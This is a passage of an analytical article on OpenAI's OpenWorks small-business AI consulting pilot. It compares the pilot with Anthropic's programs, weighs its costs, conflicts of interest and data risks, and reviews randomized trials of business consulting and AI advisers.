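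In 635 exit surveys, attendees most often named the guided building session as the highlight. Nearly two-thirds asked for hands-on help with using AI after the workshop. This may be the best evidence that owners want something like OpenWorks, and it comes from a competitor. It probably overstates demand among small businesses in general, since these owners had already given up half a day to learn about AI. Some who asked for help also might not set aside a working day for it.

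Anthropic responded by planning more workshops. In September it started a second tour and a program to train local organizations as teachers. OpenAI began its own trainer program the same month. The companies are also courting business owners in some of the same places. Chicago was the first stop on Anthropic's tour, Cleveland hosted its trial run in March, and both cities are OpenWorks pilot communities.

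Anthropic's Claude Corps, announced in June 2026, is closer to OpenWorks in method but helps nonprofits, such as food banks, instead of businesses. Anthropic has committed an initial $150 million to train 1,000 fellows and pay them $85,000 each to work full-time and in person at nonprofits for a year. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science, employs the fellows, and another nonprofit, Social Finance, leads the evaluation. The first 100 fellows were due to start in October, with more to follow in March and August 2027.

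Claude Corps fellows cost less per day than OpenWorks Partners. If the $150 million covers all 1,000 fellows, each costs $150,000, including benefits, training and administration. Fellows train for five hours a week, which leaves 35 hours of a 40-hour week for the nonprofit, or about 219 eight-hour days over 50 weeks. That is roughly $685 a day, compared with $1,600 for an OpenWorks Partner on the full stipend. But the two programs look for different levels of experience. Claude Corps takes applicants with less than two years of full-time work, while OpenAI asks its applicants for a real problem they have already solved with AI.

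The nonprofit also gets much more time. A fellow is still there in the fourth month, when a new tool may stop working because somebody has renamed a spreadsheet column. But a five-person shop could hardly find enough work for a full-time AI fellow, or the time to supervise one, so a few days from someone experienced would suit it better.

| Program | Who gets help | Who helps | For how long | Who pays | Product |
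|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorks | Independent small businesses | OpenWorks Partners | A share of four days a month; total not stated | OpenAI | ChatGPT Business, free for three months |
| OpenAI Partner Network | Mostly larger companies | Consultancies and installers | Depends on the project | The customer, with some OpenAI money | OpenAI's business products |
| Claude for Small Business | Small businesses | Nobody in person; the owner uses ready-made workflows | As long as the owner subscribes | The owner | Claude |
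| Anthropic's workshops | About 100 owners per stop | Anthropic, Tenex and local hosts | Half a day | Free to owners | Claude Max, free for one month |
| Claude Corps | Nonprofits | Fellows early in their careers | One year, full-time | Anthropic | Claude |

Google funded existing advisors through its 2024 grant to the SBDCs. Google and Microsoft also sell AI assistants within their office software, which many small firms already use. An OpenWorks Partner may therefore meet owners who have another company's AI tool but have never opened it.

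### What OpenAI may get for its money

OpenAI presents OpenWorks as help for small businesses and has not stated a commercial aim. The most obvious possible aim is to find paying customers. Faisal infers this in his article on the launch, noting that every business that learns to run on ChatGPT might subscribe once the free months end.

Subscriptions from the businesses that partners visit probably won't repay the stipends soon. Three days of help could cost OpenAI $6,000. If the business then kept five seats, OpenAI would need to earn $100 a month per seat to recover the money within a year of paid use, or $50 to recover it within two. If only half the businesses subscribed, it would need twice as much per seat. These figures exclude the cost of running the AI.

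The community workshops might bring in customers more cheaply, since a partner can teach 20 owners in one day. Many attendees may already use ChatGPT on a consumer plan, and OpenAI would gain more from moving their whole team to a shared workspace than from a single personal subscription. A team with shared instructions and connected apps also has more to lose by leaving.

OpenAI could also learn a lot from the visits. A partner who spends a day in a restaurant sees what the owner tries first and where ChatGPT fails, which is hard to learn from messages alone. Anthropic openly uses its workshops this way. Ochman writes that the second tour will collect feedback to improve the product, and the first showed that many owners who chatted with Claude every day had never tried its more capable features. OpenAI would benefit in the same way only if partners reported back, and it has not said publicly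 how they will.

OpenAI also likely gains political goodwill. It published its SBDC announcement under the heading "Global Affairs", the name of its department that deals with governments. Local owners who had a good experience could help OpenAI as it faces new state laws and unease about AI and jobs. Anthropic similarly announced Claude Corps alongside its policy proposals on AI's effects on work. These political benefits wouldn't make the help less useful to small businesses, but they may affect which successes OpenAI publicizes.

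### Advice from someone OpenAI pays

Few owners or consultants appear to have commented publicly on OpenWorks in its first two weeks. The clearest criticism concerns similar programs. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI wants to help your small business grow*, about OpenAI's July training program, ends with "if you use ChatGPT more". The headline on an Associated Press story about Claude Corps, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026), includes the objection that "the fox can't guard the henhouse".

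The same concern applies to OpenWorks. Suppose an owner wants help chasing unpaid invoices. ChatGPT might do this well through a plugin, but so might Claude or the reminder feature in the owner's existing accounting software. An independent advisor could compare all three. An OpenWorks Partner has a stipend from OpenAI and three free months of ChatGPT Business to give away, so ChatGPT will usually be the easiest to suggest. The partner may sincerely believe it is the best choice, having used it more than any other tool.

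Faisal doesn't mention any rule on whether partners may recommend a rival's product, though the promised practice with tools owners already use leaves some room for other companies' software.

In OpenAI's defense, the owner knows who is paying and chooses the project. A partner who lives in the same town also has a reputation to protect, and a tool that the staff abandon after a month won't help that reputation. A vendor's help with its own product can still be worth having, but a problem arises if the owner mistakes it for impartial advice on whether to buy the product.

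A partner's incentive to favor ChatGPT depends on how OpenAI sets the stipend. A partner who gets the same amount whether or not a business subscribes has only a mild incentive, but a stipend that rose with the number of subscriptions would be a sales commission. OpenAI has not explained what a partner must do to receive the full amount. Paying a fixed amount and giving partners written permission to recommend other products would answer most of the objection.

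Owners who want a second opinion can ask an SBDC advisor, who doesn't depend on an OpenAI stipend. The SBDC network has taken money from Google and training from OpenAI. This support might make its advisors more favorable toward AI in general, but because it comes from two competitors, it gives them less reason to prefer one of them.

### The bill after three months

A business may come to rely on a tool during the free months and then have to pay to keep it. OpenAI's small-business page doesn't list a price per seat. For a team of five, every $10 in the monthly price per seat adds $600 to the annual bill, or $450 in the first year, when three months are free.

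At $20 each, five seats would cost $100 a month, which is as much as most owners in the Goldman Sachs survey spent on AI altogether. The total could also vary with seat type and usage. OpenAI's *Get up to $500 worth of credits toward your first ChatGPT Business*, a page for a promotion that has since ended, confirms that the plan now has Premium seats. OpenAI also lets businesses manage workspace credits as well as seats, so an owner whose tool runs all day has reason to ask about charges for heavy use.

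Not every employee will need a seat. If a partner sets up a routine for writing product listings, only the employee who writes them needs one. How much a business depends on the subscription varies with what the partner builds. A new price list or a finished ad campaign remains useful after the owner cancels, but a dot that answers customers' emails through the company's ChatGPT account does not. ChatGPT Business also includes Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software, which a partner could use to make a small program that runs without ChatGPT. The owner would then no longer pay a monthly charge for AI, but someone might have to repair the code.

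Small firms already depend on software they don't control. Ochman describes a five-person business in Tennessee that handles compliance work for trucking companies. It had already lost 60% of its clients in a downturn when the supplier of its main software gave it 30 days' notice. The staff rebuilt the system with Claude, and by Ochman's account their error rate on fuel tax filings fell from 7% to zero. The business no longer depends on that supplier, but it may now need Claude to maintain the replacement. The case comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to choose a success.

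A partner should therefore explain at the first visit what will stop working if the owner doesn't subscribe. The best time to decide is probably the second month, when the owner knows roughly how many hours the tool saves and can still switch to something cheaper before the first bill.

### Customer records and the person at the desk

Before its May launch, Anthropic surveyed small-business owners, and half named data security as their biggest hesitation about AI. Ochman writes that the first questions at every stop on the tour were about data, such as what Claude can access once an owner connects QuickBooks.

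OpenAI promises not to train on ChatGPT Business data by default and states that customers own their inputs and outputs. It encrypts the data in storage and in transit, and administrators can require two-factor authentication. These terms are reasonable for a small firm, and probably stricter than those a bookkeeper gets by pasting invoices into a personal account.

The terms cover OpenAI's handling of the data, but OpenWorks also brings a person into the business, and encryption doesn't control what that person remembers or copies onto a laptop. A partner helping with a menu needs to see little that diners can't, while one automating payroll may see every employee's wages and bank details, and in a small town may know the employees. The partner probably also works for other local clients, possibly including a competitor.

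Faisal reports no confidentiality rules for partners, but a business can partly protect itself by giving the partner a separate login with limited access, testing the tool on made-up records, and closing the login when the work is finished. It should also have the partner build inside the company's own workspace, because the company's administrator can't control who has access to data in the partner's personal account.

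HireEffect, a company on Anthropic's tour, had gone further. The 20-person Dallas firm handles payroll data for its clients. Before it let its staff use Claude, it built a register of every workflow and a way to remove personal details, Ochman reports. Most small businesses won't have the skill to build a way to remove personal details, so that would make a good early project for a partner. The register needs only a spreadsheet, and it would help the next person who has to work out what the partner set up.

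### Competition for local consultants

Free AI help could take work from people who charge for it. Roughly one in five people at Anthropic's workshops was already a consultant or educator teaching other small businesses, according to Ochman. That would be about 200 people across ten cities. A consultant who charges $1,000 a day will find it hard to win a first project from an owner who can get a similar day of help for free.

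In most places the pilot is too small to do much harm, and few of these owners would have paid a consultant's full price anyway. If an owner who has seen one tool work wants another that the partner has no time to build, a free project might create a paying client.

The effect could be larger in a town the size of Incline Village, where two consultants might compete for the same few dozen clients. If OpenAI chose one of them, that consultant would get the stipend and an introduction to many of the town's businesses. The other can apply too, since OpenAI takes applications from small teams as well as individuals, but a small town may not need a second partner.

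Consultants who recommend several companies' products would have the most to lose, because a free service built around ChatGPT would compete with them for the same business owners. OpenAI could reduce the harm to them by making some of them partners and letting them keep recommending the products they do now. It could also limit the free days each business gets, so that owners pay for larger projects.

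## What experiments show about consulting and AI in small firms

Nobody appears to have run a randomized trial of OpenWorks, which is only two weeks old. Such a trial picks at random which businesses get help, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the help. The nearest evidence comes from four trials of other programs, two on ordinary business consulting and two on AI. The OpenWorks row in this table assumes that a partner spends three full days with each business.

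| Program | Typical firm | Help per firm | Who chose the project | AI used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 2008–09 | 14 employees, many trades | About 208 hours over a year | Owner and consultant | None |
| Colombia, 2013–16 | 59 employees, making car parts | 500 hours alone or 408 in a group, over about six months | Mostly the consultants, after a diagnosis | None |
| Kenya, from 2023 | A year-old business with a young owner | Unlimited chat with an AI adviser | Owner | GPT-4 |
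| Startups worldwide, 2025 | Early-stage, aiming for fast growth | Up to about 10 hours of case studies, plus training that every firm got | Founders | Models from several companies |
| OpenWorks | Independent local business | 24 hours | Owner | ChatGPT |

### Why volunteers can mislead

In a hypothetical town with 100 shops, 20 have ambitious owners, whose sales will grow by 10% this year with or without help. Sales at the other 80 will grow by 2%. The 20 ambitious owners sign up with a partner, and the tools they build are useless. Their sales still grow by 10% and the rest by 2%, so the partner appears to have added 8 percentage points to sales growth.

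If the partner had room for only 10 of the 20, choosing them by lottery would reveal the mistake. If the tools had no effect, the winners and losers would both grow by 10%. If the tools added 3 percentage points, the winners would grow by 13% and the losers by 10%.

Timing can also make help look more effective than it is, because an owner who asks for help after a terrible spring will often have a better summer anyway. The 78% and 42% figures from OpenAI's Small Business AI Jam have no comparison group to correct for either problem.

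OpenAI could hold a lottery for OpenWorks cheaply. Where more businesses apply than a partner can visit, some will have to wait, and drawing lots is a fair way to decide which. Partners would have to include the owners they already know in the draw, and some partners might resist that.

### A year of consulting in Mexico

In *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018) followed 432 firms in the Mexican state of Puebla that had expressed interest in subsidized consulting. A computer picked 150 in front of government officials and a notary, and the other 282 formed the comparison group. Consultants from nine local consulting firms offered each of the 150 four hours a week for a year. They started with a day of diagnosis, then agreed with the owner on what to work on. Among eight firms the researchers studied closely, six wrote down what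 the business was for and where it was going, five improved their accounts, and only one worked on prices.

Of the 150 firms, 80 took up the offer. Most of the others said they could no longer afford their share of the fee, although the state paid 90% of it for the smallest firms. The 80 had 19 employees on average, compared with 9 at the firms that declined, and were already much more productive. To avoid counting this head start as a benefit of consulting, Bruhn and colleagues compared all 150 firms that got the offer with all 282 that did not. This comparison is fair, but it understates what consulting did for the firms that used it, since almost half of the 150 never did.

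When the researchers surveyed the firms again a few months after the consulting ended, productivity (sales relative to staff and assets) was 0.21 standard deviations higher in the group with the offer. A gain of that size would move a firm from the middle of the ranking past about 8 in every 100 competitors. The margin of error was about 0.22 either way, so the true gain could be close to zero. Sales and staff numbers showed no clear change, and profits clearly rose only when the researchers left out the most extreme values.

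Over the long run, firms offered consulting had an estimated 5.7 more employees than they would have had without the offer, an increase of 57%, according to Mexican social security records for 2010 to 2014. But the records covered only 57% of the firms, and the agency released only group averages and how much firms varied around them. The estimate therefore rests on 14 averages, one for each of the two groups in each of seven years. The gap in employees was not large enough in any single year to rule out chance.

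One very successful firm may explain much of the gap. The average and spread for 2013 imply that at least one of the 89 firms offered consulting had about 500 registered employees. That firm alone would raise the group's average by between five and six employees, and the whole gap that year was 6.7. The consultants may well have helped it grow, but a typical small firm is unlikely to see similar growth.

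The program resembles OpenWorks in that local consultants worked with small firms in many trades and the owner had a say in the project. The biggest difference is time, since 208 hours is almost nine times what three days with a partner would provide. A consultant who comes every week for a year can help an owner rethink what the business sells and who does what, while a partner with three days will usually have to take the business as it is and speed up one task.

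The Mexican consulting was also cheap, at about $57 an hour before the subsidy, or just under $12,000 for the year. That is only about twice the stipend cost of three OpenWorks days. Prices in Puebla in 2008 are a poor guide to American prices today, but the comparison shows that OpenAI gets little consulting time for its money.

More contact doesn't guarantee better results. Bruhn and colleagues cite an earlier trial of one-on-one consulting for very small businesses, whose effects were negative at first and later disappeared. They also describe several trials of classroom training, most of which improved owners' business practices but did little for sales or profits. One exception was a course built on simple rules of thumb, which helped owners with little schooling and poor business habits. An OpenWorks Partner planning a monthly workshop might copy that approach by teaching three useful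 routines instead of every ChatGPT feature.

### Individual and group consulting in Colombia

In a trial with 17 Indian textile firms, intensive consulting raised productivity by 17%, but it would have cost about $250,000 per firm at market rates. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020) later tested two cheaper versions on 159 makers of car parts in Colombia.

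All the firms first received a two-week diagnosis of 141 management practices, from budgeting to machine maintenance. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups of 53. In one group, each firm got its own team of specialists, who trained its managers and then visited regularly. In another, consultants worked with three to eight firms at a time, usually in a conference room, and also visited each plant once a month. The third group got no further help. Group consulting cost $10,500 per firm, compared with $28,950 for individual consulting, because several firms shared each consultant's time.

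Group and individual consulting improved management by about the same amount. A year after the consulting, firms that received it scored 8 to 10 percentage points higher on the 141 practices than firms that didn't, which scored 56%. The effects on sales differed more. Group consulting raised sales by 28% to 33% over the next three years. It also raised annual profits by an estimated $273,000 at firms with average sales of about $2.3 million. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, ran from $17,400 to $528,000. Individual consulting raised sales by an estimated 5% to 13%, and by one calculation the interval ran from a 7% fall to a 38% rise.

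The evidence is too weak to conclude that group consulting works better than individual consulting. With 53 firms in each arm, the difference could be partly due to chance, and a delay in government funding meant that the groups started more than a year later, in different economic conditions. The sales and profit figures come from a government survey that included only 120 of the 159 firms and missed more of the small and young ones. The gain in jobs from group consulting was smaller among small firms, so the sales results may also overstate the program's effect. Still, the benefits seem to have lasted. *Group Consulting Produces Lasting Economic Gains for Auto Parts Firms in Colombia*, published by Innovations for Poverty Action, which helped collect the data, reports sustained effects over ten years.

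Firms in the same group tended to improve the same practices at the same time. They did not improve more when another member was already good at the practice, so the benefit may have come from trying something together and comparing experiences. This evidence is only suggestive, because the program assigned firms to groups mainly by location.

The consultants also judged why firms had not adopted about 150 recommended practices. In 58% of cases they thought the owner wrongly believed the practice wouldn't be profitable, and in only 6% did they blame a lack of money or staff. The consultants may be biased, since they recommend such practices for a living. But if they are even roughly right, free help alone won't persuade a skeptical restaurant owner, who will also need to see a result.

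Iacovone and colleagues suspect that the Colombian consultants were slow to give firms something they could use. The consultants spent much of their time teaching firms to measure performance and seldom gave direct recommendations, such as which product to export. OpenWorks has an advantage because a partner can build something in the first few days that the owner can try immediately. A factory with 59 employees has separate managers for finance and production, whereas the owner of a small shop may do both jobs and have nobody to send to a training session.

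The group format may be the most useful idea for OpenWorks to borrow. A partner who divides four days a month equally among five shops gives each about six hours. If the five owners instead met the partner together for four half-days, each would get 16 hours, and the partner would still have two days for visits. The owners would have to leave their shops more often, and direct competitors probably shouldn't share a group. The Colombian groups met for 92 four-hour sessions, and OpenAI's planned monthly workshop would be comparable only if the same owners kept coming back.

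### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave business owners an AI adviser and no human consultant. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and has long since surpassed. As a test of the technology, the trial is now mainly of historical interest, but what the owners did with the advice is still relevant.

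The researchers recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook ads. The median participant was 26, with a college degree and a year-old business. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to $340 near the top. About half the entrepreneurs were randomly assigned free, unlimited access to the adviser through WhatsApp, and the rest received a business guide. Earlier research had found that such guides almost never help, but giving one to the comparison group made it less likely that owners with the adviser would do better, or report doing better, merely because they had received attention.

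An owner could ask about anything, from hatching chickens to bankruptcy, and the adviser was set up to reply with three to five practical suggestions. The average owner sent 17 messages and received almost 24 suggestions. Forty-seven of the 322 owners with access never used it.

The researchers surveyed owners four times over the next two months about revenue and profits. An index combining the two measures was 0.05 standard deviations higher among owners with the adviser (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16), so there was no clear average effect. The researchers had also planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had been doing well with owners whose businesses had not.

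The weaker half scored 0.09 standard deviations lower on the index with the adviser (interval 0.03 to 0.15), a loss of about 8% in revenue or profit. The stronger half scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, a gain of about 15%, though the interval (−0.02 to 0.38) just includes zero. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and a possible gain of over 15%.

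Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar suggestions, so the difference seems to come from which suggestions they followed. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Weaker owners turned to discounts and advertising. In the comparison group, 39% of weaker owners mentioned at least one of these, and access to the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points.

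A discount could hurt a business. Suppose a shop sells an item for $10 that costs it $6, earning $4. If it cuts the price by 10%, it earns $3 per item and must sell a third more to earn the same total. Advertising also costs money before it brings in customers, so a two-month survey period may have missed later benefits for some businesses. Otis and colleagues looked for these explanations after seeing the main results, which makes the explanations less certain than the results.

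In earlier experiments with assigned tasks, such as writing customer support messages, AI usually helped the weakest workers most. Running a business is different because the owner has to decide which tasks are worth doing.

An OpenWorks Partner who understands the business could help with that decision, perhaps by advising a struggling owner against an ad campaign or suggesting they spend $100 first and count the customers it brings in. OpenAI looks for applicants with AI experience, but they may not know how to run a shop, and a partner who knows little about pricing could help an owner carry out a bad idea faster.

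Newer tools might also give better advice. The Kenyan adviser had only the information its developers had supplied about small firms in Kenya and what the owner typed, whereas ChatGPT Business can connect to the apps where a firm keeps its records. A tool that can look up the profit on each item is more likely to spot a harmful discount. The Kenyan results are a reason to test whether owners would then make better choices.

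OpenAI could run a trial of about the same size within the pilot. In a year, 20 partners could visit 320 businesses, spending three days at each, while another 320 stayed on a waiting list. If American shops varied as the Kenyan businesses did, the trial could measure the average effect to within about 0.11 standard deviations. It could then detect a large benefit but could easily miss a small one. Reporting weaker and stronger businesses separately would also be wise, because an average near zero could again hide losses among the owners who most need help.

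### Helping startups find uses for AI

The most recent trial tested whether firms that already have AI tools and know how to operate them benefit from learning where to use them. *Mapping AI into Production*, a March 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, reports on the trial, which involved 515 startups from around the world in an online program run by the business school INSEAD. Koning also worked on the Kenyan trial.

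All the startups received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training. About half, chosen at random, attended workshops on how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The program lasted ten weeks, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau's summary of the paper, reports that the workshops took an hour a week. One case study described a company that had automated all eight steps of collecting customer payments, where another firm might have used AI only to write the reminder.

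Startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the comparison group, or 2.7 more each, mainly in developing products and planning strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for labor did not change.

This is a striking return on about ten hours of workshops, but the revenue figure should be treated with caution. The abstract gives no margin of error for it, and the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Only about a third of the startups had any revenue at the start, Buteau notes, so a few fast growers could raise the average a lot. The registered plan for *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025) listed revenue as a secondary outcome. The main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress,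 and whether the firm was still operating six months after the program. The working paper came out before those six months had passed.

Founders reported their own AI uses, and those who had spent weeks hearing about creative uses may have been more likely to notice and mention theirs. The rise in paying customers is harder to explain that way, so it is probably the best evidence that the workshops changed more than founders' survey answers.

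The trial supports spending time on the choice of project in OpenWorks. Without guidance, many owners will ask for help with emails or social media posts because they already know AI can write them. A partner could begin the first visit with a few examples from similar businesses, such as a restaurant that had AI compare its orders with its sales to find out what it was throwing away. The owner could then choose a project. As the program goes on, OpenAI could collect partners' best examples, with the owners' permission, and share them with new partners.

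The startups were very different from the businesses OpenWorks is meant for, though, and some would not have qualified under its rules. Their founders had signed up for weeks of technical training and were still working out how to run their companies. A shop that has run the same way for 20 years has staff, suppliers and habits to consider, and its owner may not have even an hour a week to spare.

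An established business also has a harder time growing as fast as a startup. A startup earning $2,000 a month can reach $3,800 by winning one or two good customers. A restaurant earning $60,000 a month would need to reach $114,000 to match that growth. If its tables are already full most evenings, a partner would do better to look for ways to cut food waste and save the owner time.
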